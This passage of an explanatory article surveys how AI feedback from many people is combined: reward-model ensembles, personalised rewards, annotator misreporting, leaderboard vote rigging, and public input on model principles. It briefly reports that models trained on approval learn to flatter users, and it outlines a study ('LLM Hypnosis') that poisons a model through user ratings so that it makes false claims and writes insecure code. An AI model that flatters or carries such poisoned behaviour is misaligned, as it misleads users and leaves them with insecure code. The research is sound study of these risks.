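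With three or more responses, an ensemble of reward functions can match how annotators split on every pair and still give people the wrong answers, because pooled comparisons do not show first choices. Suppose half of the annotators rank the responses B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. An ensemble split evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A is perfectly calibrated, because the annotators and the ensemble both split evenly on every pair. If the system draws one of these reward functions at random and gives its top response, it gives A half the time, although nobody ranks A first, and never gives B, which half of the annotators rank first.

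The definition also assumes that each policy always picks the response with the higher reward, but a policy trained with a KL penalty sometimes picks the other one. If the base policy produces A and B equally often, the rewards differ by 1, and $\beta = 1$, then each policy picks its preferred response 73% of the time. The 70–30 mixture then produces A only 59% of the time.

A single Bradley-Terry reward could also reproduce a 70–30 split, with a reward gap of 0.85 at $\beta = 1$. But an ensemble lets each policy keep to one point of view across prompts. It can also represent a Condorcet cycle. Three equally weighted reward functions, one each for the rankings of Mara, Nils and Petra, reproduce all their two-thirds majorities, which no single reward can do.

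### How many reward functions it takes

The number of reward functions depends only on the error one accepts, however many annotators or prompts there are. To prove this, Halpern and colleagues draw $k$ annotators at random and give their reward functions equal weight. On any pair, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}.$$

At least one such ensemble must do as well as the average, so $1/(4\varepsilon)$ reward functions, rounded up, are enough for an error of $\varepsilon$. An error of 0.01, which means predictions are typically off by about 10 percentage points, requires at most 25.

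The proof uses the annotators' complete reward functions, which nobody observes. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble from the shares alone is NP-hard, even for one prompt with every share known exactly.

A calibrated ensemble could include a reward function that almost everyone would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove such outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. In the least divided dataset they used, an average of 16% of annotators were in the minority on a pair, so every reward function disagrees with a random annotator at least 16% of the time. If the ensemble starts with a calibration error of 0.01, the bound on its error after removal is above 0.25 for any outlier threshold that a reward function could exceed. Even an ensemble that split evenly on every pair would satisfy that bound.

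### Training on what the ensemble still gets wrong

The practical method adds one reward model at a time:

1. Fit a reward model to the observed shares, instead of to majority votes.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's predicted share from the observed share.
3. Fit another reward model to the remainder, then recompute all the weights.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds or until the error on separate validation data stops falling.

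If the first model ranks A above B and 70% of annotators prefer A, the remainder for A is −0.3, which pushes the next model towards B. However, the published loss depends on which response is listed first in the data. If B is listed first, the remainder is +0.3, so the next model is trained to give B a 30% chance of winning and still ranks A higher.

The researchers trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta.

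| Dataset | Comparisons | Votes per comparison | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

On new prompts, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single model that always sides with the majority, and the gains levelled off at about six models. That single model is an easy baseline to beat because it always takes a side, so it can never predict that, for example, 70% of people prefer one response. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can, so it would be a harder baseline.

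Some of the disagreement may also be noise. If four annotators tossed coins, the average majority would be 69%, which is more than MultiPref's 63%. For HelpSteer2, coin tosses would give about 72%. (The votes in PersonalLLM came from ten existing reward models, not from people.)

The researchers tested whether the reward models differed by having each one rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed, but sometimes only in style. On whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five reward models all chose cautious answers that varied in tone and length. All the candidate answers came from one model, so they may not have expressed any real disagreement.

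### Learning one person's reward from a few comparisons

Drawing a policy at random represents the population but often disappoints the person asking. With a 70–30 split, people get the answer they prefer 58% of the time on average, compared with 70% if the system always sides with the majority. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give the example of a 51–49 split, where siding with the majority leaves 49% of users always unhappy and drawing at random leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. They propose finding out what the individual user prefers.

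Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use a neural network that turns a user's answers to a few comparisons into a probability distribution over a vector $z$. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input. They train both to predict that user's other answers, with a penalty that keeps the distribution of $z$ close to a fixed one. Because the scale of each user's rewards is arbitrary, they can replace a response's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other responses, a kind of personal Borda count.

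The researchers tested the method on two simulated users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty. With GPT-2, it predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for a pooled reward model. With four users, the figures were 61% and 53%. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, so the pooled model had little chance of doing well. In simulated robot tasks, asking the most informative questions halved the number needed.

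Barreto and colleagues give each user a linear reward and learn the features from all annotators' comparisons. They then freeze the features and fit only the weights to a new user's answers with a simple regression. They simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable qualities, such as length. After ten comparisons per person, the model predicted about 70% of the choices of 500 new users. Fitting new weights to the features of a pooled reward model brought no improvement, so it evidently matters that training uses information about which answers came from the same person. Their method and that of Poddar and colleagues performed equally well on the latter's four-user benchmark.

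Barreto and colleagues also bound the error on new users. Part of this bound remains no matter how many comparisons the same annotators make, but it shrinks towards zero as the number of annotators grows.

Developers sometimes do not know which answers came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* describes a method for this case, designed for robots and simulated vehicles. The method represents each recorded behaviour as a vector and, in every comparison, subtracts the rejected vector from the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions in which these differences vary. The method keeps each direction and its opposite, and weights them by how well they predict a new user's answers.

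Reversing a label flips the sign of a difference, which affects the analysis only by changing the average difference. When a crowd splits evenly, the directions therefore hardly depend on what people preferred and mostly reflect how the recorded behaviours vary. The method works if those behaviours vary in ways that users care about.

The hardest test used a simulated kitchen robot and four users, each of whom wanted a different task done.

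| Method | Correct predictions of choices | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 55% | 0% |
| Poddar and colleagues | 52% | 10% |
| New method, anonymous data | 72% | 5% |
| New method, annotators identified | 78% | 66% |

With anonymous data, the method predicted preferences much better than the older methods, but the robot it produced almost never did what its user wanted. The anonymous version did better on a simpler reaching task, where it beat both older methods. None of these tests involved a language model.

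### Choosing whose feedback to collect next

Personalised models serve people badly if the training data describe them badly. The method of Ding and colleagues, introduced in the section on multi-party RLHF, decides which comparisons people should label instead of an AI simulator. If $U_i$ is the accuracy of the labels attributed to person $i$, the value of asking that person about comparison $j$ is approximately proportional to

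$$s_{ij}\;w_i\;(U_i + 0.5)^{\rho-1},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the simulator's expected error on that comparison, estimated with other AI models, and $w_i$ is the person's priority. With $\rho = 1$, only total accuracy counts. With $\rho = -5$, a person at 78% accuracy gets about 20% more weight than a person at 82%. The method repeatedly picks the most valuable comparison, and Ding and colleagues prove that this maximises estimated welfare for a given number of questions.

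Doubling the priority of a randomly chosen tenth of people raised their utility by 9 to 10 percentage points when $\rho$ was 1. More than a third of the questions then went to them, which lowered both the average utility and that of the worst-served tenth. When $\rho$ was lowered to −5, the worst-served tenth recovered 1.2 to 1.5 points.

The welfare function strongly affected whose labels were accurate, but it had little effect on whom the trained policy served. In the two regions where the researchers compared welfare settings, changing the settings moved each measure of the policy's performance for people in the training data by at most 0.13 points. Using the method instead of picking comparisons at random gained at least 0.37 points. The preference labels used to train the policies were synthetic. In a small additional test, thirteen people ranked answers from four trained models by how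 well they suited a described user, rather than by their own preferences. The method's answers had an average rank of 2.3, against 2.7 for random selection.

### When lying to one's own model makes sense

Except where a source is named, this paragraph is an inference from how these methods work. If developers have frozen the shared features and a user's answers set only the weights in her own model, false answers would give her a model suited to somebody else. She has little reason to exaggerate, because there are no opposing reports to outweigh. She does have a weak motive, because the KL penalty keeps even a personal model close to the base policy. If she wants stronger adaptation, she could answer more consistently than her real preferences would lead her to. But *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* attributes the harm of misreporting to the losses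 it imposes on other people, and this exaggeration imposes none.

*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) supports this for a different kind of personalisation. It uses data from London to simulate travellers who receive incentives to choose greener transport. When the system learned preferences under realistic conditions, travellers lost more by manipulating it than they gained. Manipulation did benefit them under an idealised form of instant elicitation, where lying had no downside. A chatbot user who feigns a preference likewise gets worse answers.

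People again have a motive to lie wherever their reports shape something they share with others. If few annotators care about warmth, the model may not learn a feature for it, and then no personal weights can express that preference. A group could prevent this by exaggerating its preference. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a similar case in recommender systems, where some users jointly give a positive rating to content they would honestly rate at zero. The system then serves a minority as well as the majority, and total welfare rises. Groups would also have reason to exaggerate if their reports determined the default behaviour for new users or the limits on what any personal model may do.

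Ensembles can also give annotators a reason to lie when a system draws one reward function according to the ensemble's weights and gives that function's top response. If every annotator ranks the same response first, a perfectly calibrated ensemble always produces it. Gibbard's theorem on lotteries shows that, with at least three responses and annotators who may hold any ranking, the only strategyproof rules that respect such agreement are random dictatorships. But a random dictatorship depends on people's first choices, which cannot be determined from pooled shares. Any method that computes a calibrated ensemble from pooled shares must therefore sometimes let annotators gain by lying. Copying the reward functions of randomly drawn annotators, as in the proof about ensemble size, would be a random dictatorship and would remove this incentive, but it requires knowing each annotator's preferences.

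Removing outlier reward functions gives annotators another opportunity to report strategically. A majority could vote against a minority even on prompts where the two groups agree, so that the minority's reward function looks extreme and developers delete it.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators act strategically once they understand the aggregation rule. Most users probably don't know whether the answers they give to improve their own assistant also train a shared component, but organised groups are more likely to find out.

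### Why some decisions still need one policy

A personal model can also follow its user too closely. Halpern and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold. The paper on calibrated ensembles suggests a small ensemble as a compromise, since a handful of policies cannot match every user exactly. It does not test whether this helps, and a user who always picks the same policy would still see only one point of view. Wu and Bodhwani add that predicting each individual accurately does not show that a system represents the disagreement in a population.

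Personalised reward models can also harm people other than the user. If a user wants help writing messages to intimidate a former partner, the model can learn this preference as easily as a taste for short answers, and the former partner has no say. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features for qualities people agree on, such as safety. Developers could give such a feature the same fixed weight for every user, but choosing that weight is again a collective decision.

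Some decisions cannot be personalised because several people have to live with the same outcome. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and Namchittai, 2026) tested five frontier models in 77 scenarios where users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a deadline for adding code to a software release. It compared one agent that served everybody with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The teams produced worse results for the group in all four settings. Teams that could not communicate failed completely in two settings, and communication narrowed the gap but did not close it. A single agent avoids these coordination failures, but it still needs a rule for whose appointment to move when two patients want the same slot.

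## What real feedback contains, and whether it should count as votes

Whenever people have to share a policy, some of them could gain by misreporting what they want. Most of the evidence on how often people do this comes from leaderboards that rank AI models and from the rating buttons in chatbots, both of which let anyone give feedback.

### Rigged votes on leaderboards

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena submit a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the AI models by their scores, much as pooled RLHF ranks responses. A high rank is good publicity, so companies and their supporters have a reason to cheat.

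*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used a simulation based on Chatbot Arena's past data to estimate how many false votes an attacker would need to change the rankings. Moving the second-ranked model, which already had about 20,000 votes, to first place took 696 false votes. Moving the fifth-ranked model, which had about 48,000, to first took 3,127. The attacker would also have to go through tens of thousands of comparisons that did not include the target model. The researchers warned Chatbot Arena, which knew of no real attempts at the time, and helped it strengthen its defences. An anonymous Reddit user has claimed to have rigged the rankings and made money by betting on them, but the claim is unverified.

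A second simulation, in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. It found that a few hundred false votes can raise a model's rank if the attacker also votes on comparisons between other models. A Bradley-Terry fit links all the scores, so a vote about two rivals can move a third model up or down the ranking. The Borda count has the same weakness, which is why moving response D changed the winner from A to B in the earlier example.

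The top-ranked model can also change without any cheating, because a couple of votes will decide which of two nearly tied models comes first. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers at MIT and IBM changed the top-ranked model on one platform by removing 2 of 57,477 ratings. On another benchmark, MT-bench, they had to remove 2.74%.

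### Careless, hostile and strategic annotators

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, distinguish three sources of unreliable votes. Apathetic visitors click at random, adversarial ones try to promote a particular model, and arbitrary votes come from sincere people judging questions with no clearly better answer. The researchers replaced some votes in a set of 55,000 real Arena votes. With 10% random votes, two of the three models they tested moved five places, one up and one down. With 10% of votes rigged in a model's favour, each of the three rose at least four places. All three models appeared in few comparisons, which made their rankings easier to change. The 10% is an assumption, because nobody has measured how many visitors click at random.

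Careless votes are hard to spot because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions on five qualities, with no time limit. The highest agreement for any quality and pair of models was a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

These kinds of bad feedback need different defences. Strategic annotators, in the theory's sense, want a policy that they would like themselves, and a strategyproof method removes their reason to lie. It does much less against a saboteur, who can honestly report that he prefers the harmful answer. Careless annotators have no aim, and if a tenth of labels are coin flips, a response that would have won 73% of its comparisons wins 71%, which weakens the signal without reversing it. But, as in multi-party RLHF, a more careless group will seem to have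 weaker preferences.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) demonstrates sabotage through user ratings. An attacker could only write prompts and rate the answers, but a model trained on those ratings made false factual claims and wrote insecure code. The changes affected the model for all users. The researchers played the attacker, so the experiment shows that such an attack can work but not how often anyone tries it.

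Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, note that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, along with other labelled data, to train reward models for GPT-4. They surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and analysed the feedback features. The interface encourages quick, individual ratings and discourages discussion or collective input. This makes it harder for users to organise openly, although they could still agree elsewhere on how to rate answers.

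None of these studies documents paid annotators misreporting to get a policy they prefer. Direct evidence of this is hard to find and may not exist. Such misreporting may be rare, because hired annotators often have little stake in the model. It would also be hard to detect, since a strategic annotator's labels look like those of a sincere annotator with different preferences.

### The risk of filtering out dissent

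Developers can try to remove careless users. The method in *Users as Annotators* shows each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Suppose the population prefers the stronger model's answer with probability $p$. User $j$ then picks it with probability

$$\tfrac12 + a_j\big(p - \tfrac12\big),$$

where $a_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin flipping to 1 for full attention. If $p$ is 70%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a coin flipper 50%. The method estimates $a_j$ from each user's record and trains only on labels from attentive users.

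The record alone does not show how attentive a user is. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive, with $p = 60\%$, or mostly careless, with $a_j = 0.2$ and $p = 100\%$. The researchers therefore suggest using a few dozen expert-labelled comparisons to estimate the stronger model's win rate separately.

A harder problem is that the formula treats every attentive user as a random draw from the population. Someone with unusual tastes who reads carefully and prefers each model equally often will also pick the stronger one 50% of the time, so the filter will discard her labels as careless. It will keep the labels of a strategic user who sides with the stronger model on most questions and lies on a few.

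### Answers without a settled preference behind them

Both the filters and the voting methods assume that people have preferences to report. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that they always do. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. People often answer to be cooperative, or form a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

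The researchers looked for similar inconsistency in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful prompts are. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person rated an identical exchange at least 15 points differently on separate occasions. They judged that 25 of these involved no real opinion and that 14 involved an opinion formed on the spot. One annotator rated a stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Some of these differences may instead arise because PRISM participants usually scored several answers side by side, and the same greeting may look better next to worse answers.

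PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where the same person rated both versions, the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. This is why removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract mistakenly presents the gap between the halves, over 13 points, as the shift in average ratings caused by filtering. If both halves gave equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent one would raise the average by about 6.6 points.

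The filtered judgments may not be better. Someone who rates almost every prompt at 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the limited scale could produce part of the link between consistency and severity. Filtering would then mainly give more influence to people who rate almost everything as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering improves reward models.

They mainly argue that measurement has to come before aggregation. Each method in this field starts from a utility or a preference vector for every person. If a person's answer depends on how the question is worded, switching from the Borda count to Nash welfare won't help, because the answer doesn't describe what that person wants. "Misreport" also loses its meaning if there is no true preference to compare the report with. They propose repeating some questions later, rewording others and changing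 the order of the answers. Developers could then discard answers that reflect no opinion, improve the questions that confuse people, and use pluralistic methods on the disagreement that remains.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against relying on a better noise model instead, such as one that gives each annotator a separate choice precision. They say that the inconsistency leans towards lower harm ratings, which ordinary noise would not do, and that an answer with no opinion behind it should not enter the fit at all. They also say that even a small subset of repeated questions would be informative, in response to the objection that repeating questions is expensive.

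Consistency tests miss misreporting that is itself consistent, as the researchers acknowledge. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every test. So will a strategic annotator who sticks to a false preference vector, which is how the theory models lying.

Standard accuracy checks may not reveal these problems either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped annotators' stated preferences, and the annotators did not notice. Reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no visible change in the usual metrics.

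### Three jobs an annotator might have

Whether a label is honest depends on what the developer asked for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. Coyne does not discuss misreporting, but his distinction implies that it is wrong for a different reason in each role.

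| Role | Question for the annotator | What misreporting amounts to | Natural remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What would the designers choose? | Disobeying instructions | Designers overrule the label |
| Evidence | What is true, or what do people think? | False testimony | Comparison with facts or other witnesses |
| Authority | What should the system do? | Strategic voting | A rule that rewards honest votes |

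Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to give medication doses, and an annotator who thinks the rule is too strict marks an answer with a correct dose as better. If her job is to apply company policy, she has misreported. If she was asked which answer is more accurate, she has told the truth. If she was asked what the chatbot should do, she has cast a sincere vote. Conversely, an annotator who enjoys crude jokes might label one offensive because most people would object. He has reported community standards accurately but has not voted for what he wants.

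Disagreement also means something different in each role. In the first, it is mostly error, so a majority label is usually good enough. When annotators provide factual evidence, a large group can be more reliable than its members, as Condorcet's jury theorem shows. If each annotator is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of eleven 92%. When people want different things, there is no correct answer for the majority to find, and the question is whose wishes should prevail. Most of social choice theory addresses this question, so it fits the authority role best.

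Few annotators clearly hold that role. Coyne argues that they need to be a random or representative sample of the public, and that the designers probably also have to agree to accept their decisions. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, which fits how they screened annotators. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which is closer to asking for evidence. If a company selects people who agree with it and presents the result as the public's choice, it appears to hand over responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping control.

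Coyne recommends separate training data for separate questions. Designers can decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. Knowledgeable annotators should check doses, and a representative sample can report what the community finds offensive. Annotators with authority should decide whether the chatbot takes a stand on a political controversy. Coyne accepts that someone must still decide how much each set of labels counts when they conflict, and says the same three options apply to that decision.

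### The case for social choice

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers who train on many people's feedback are already combining preferences, usually by a rule nobody chose. If developers chose the rule openly, they could use what voting theorists know about its faults. Conitzer and colleagues expect a wider range of contributors to make the system fairer, catch more mistakes and win more public acceptance.

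In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, a chosen voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. Developers then simulate a representative population and combine its predicted ratings. This could correct for an unrepresentative pool of annotators, but only if the characteristics predict opinions well. In the study by Ali and colleagues, demographic traits alone explained little of the disagreement.

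In an example of strategic rating from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. By reporting 0, he can lower the mean from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6 as long as he has only one vote. If he opened two more accounts and gave an honest 3 from all three, the ratings would be 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median would fall to 3. Conitzer and colleagues point out that online voting therefore also needs false-name-proofness, which means that nobody gains by taking part under several identities. This may matter more than ordinary strategyproofness for leaderboards and user ratings.

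They share some of the doubts about whether preferences are stable but are wary of correcting for instability. A correction might remove real information, and a developer could abuse it to discard inconvenient feedback. In PluriHarms, a filter that sounds neutral changed nearly one in five majority judgments, which shows how much the decision to correct could affect the results.

### Negotiated standards and fixed limits

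Some critics think preferences are the wrong basis for alignment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a preference ordering leaves out the reasons behind people's values, and that some values can't be compared on a common scale. They would instead align a system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate and agree on those standards. A person can accept such standards without liking every answer the system gives.

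A defender of social choice can reply that the theory covers more than preferences over answers. Conitzer and colleagues explain that it also covers judgments about propositions, and even principles that "vote" on responses. Negotiation also needs a rule for when talks fail. If every party has a veto, each has a reason to exaggerate how unacceptable a compromise would be, much as annotators do under MaxMin-RLHF.

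Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object to both approaches. They argue that a negotiation between parties with harmful values may simply endorse those values. They propose limits that no vote can change. A system should aim for competence, meaning that it tracks reality and solves the user's problem, but only by accurate, honest and lawful means. Cultural adaptation and collective choice would operate within those limits, for instance in deciding how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

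Kazeev and Phan's best evidence is that people say they want honest, accurate AI, but raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models trained on approval learn to flatter. This is a strong objection to using quick ratings as votes. It is a weaker objection to asking people which principles a model should follow, since Kazeev and Phan themselves say that people endorse honesty when they consider it in general.

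They also cite harmful views that many people hold, such as the belief, shared by about 30% of adults worldwide, that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. But the proposed limits do not clearly exclude this view. Physical punishment at home is lawful in over 130 jurisdictions, and a model could describe its harms accurately and still help a parent who wanted obedience above all. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines how to measure competence, so competence does not rule it out either. To exclude it, someone has to make a further judgment about harm to other people.

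Kazeev and Phan answer six objections, two of which bear directly on collective choice. To the objection that limits set without a vote lack democratic legitimacy, they reply that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that the annotation budgets that determine whose preferences enter the data aren't democratic either. To the objection that the limits reflect a particular culture, they grant that every defence comes from some tradition, but argue that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable law can each be judged by a standard other than popular opinion. This argument is convincing for a medication dose but less so for lawfulness, because they do not want models to follow every unjust statute, and people disagree about which statutes are unjust. Kazeev and Phan accept that the limits are open to dispute and suggest publishing them with reasons, so that affected communities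 can challenge them.

### Asking the public about principles

Two companies have asked members of the public what principles a model should follow, which avoids treating quick ratings as votes. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a language model. Their project, Collective Constitutional AI, used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

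Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike and scores each statement by roughly the product of the groups' agreement rates, a rule that resembles Nash welfare. With two equal groups, a statement with 95% support in one and 40% in the other scores 0.38, while a statement with 70% and 65% scores 0.46, although both have the same overall support. The organisers selected high-scoring statements, merged similar ones and rewrote them as principles.

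Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The first showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, and the two did about equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. These tests do not show whether the participants would have preferred the model they helped shape. Anthropic later added a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

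A survey company recruited the participants, which made it hard to vote under several names, but the scoring rule is still open to strategic voting. In the two-group example, if about 60 of 500 people in the first group pretended to disagree with the second statement, its score would fall below that of the first. A small faction that formed a separate group could have more effect, because the product ignores group size, as MaxMin-RLHF does. The organisers' editing limits such a faction's influence but also gives the organisers influence over the result.

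OpenAI took a different approach in 2025 with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. It asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to rank possible answers to prompts where people's values differ, then compared their rankings with those the document implied. The rankings mostly matched. OpenAI used the differences to draft changes, adopted some and left out others, including one that would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences.

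No voting rule bound OpenAI to the participants' choices. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion and the company kept the authority. Staff reviewed each change, which limited what anyone could gain by exaggerating, but honest participants had no guaranteed influence either. Cooper and Zafiroglu doubt that even public deliberation about rules for a model's answers would fundamentally change the balance of power between companies and the public. They want companies to discuss with the public what the models are for, which people are not asked when they rate answers or vote on principles.
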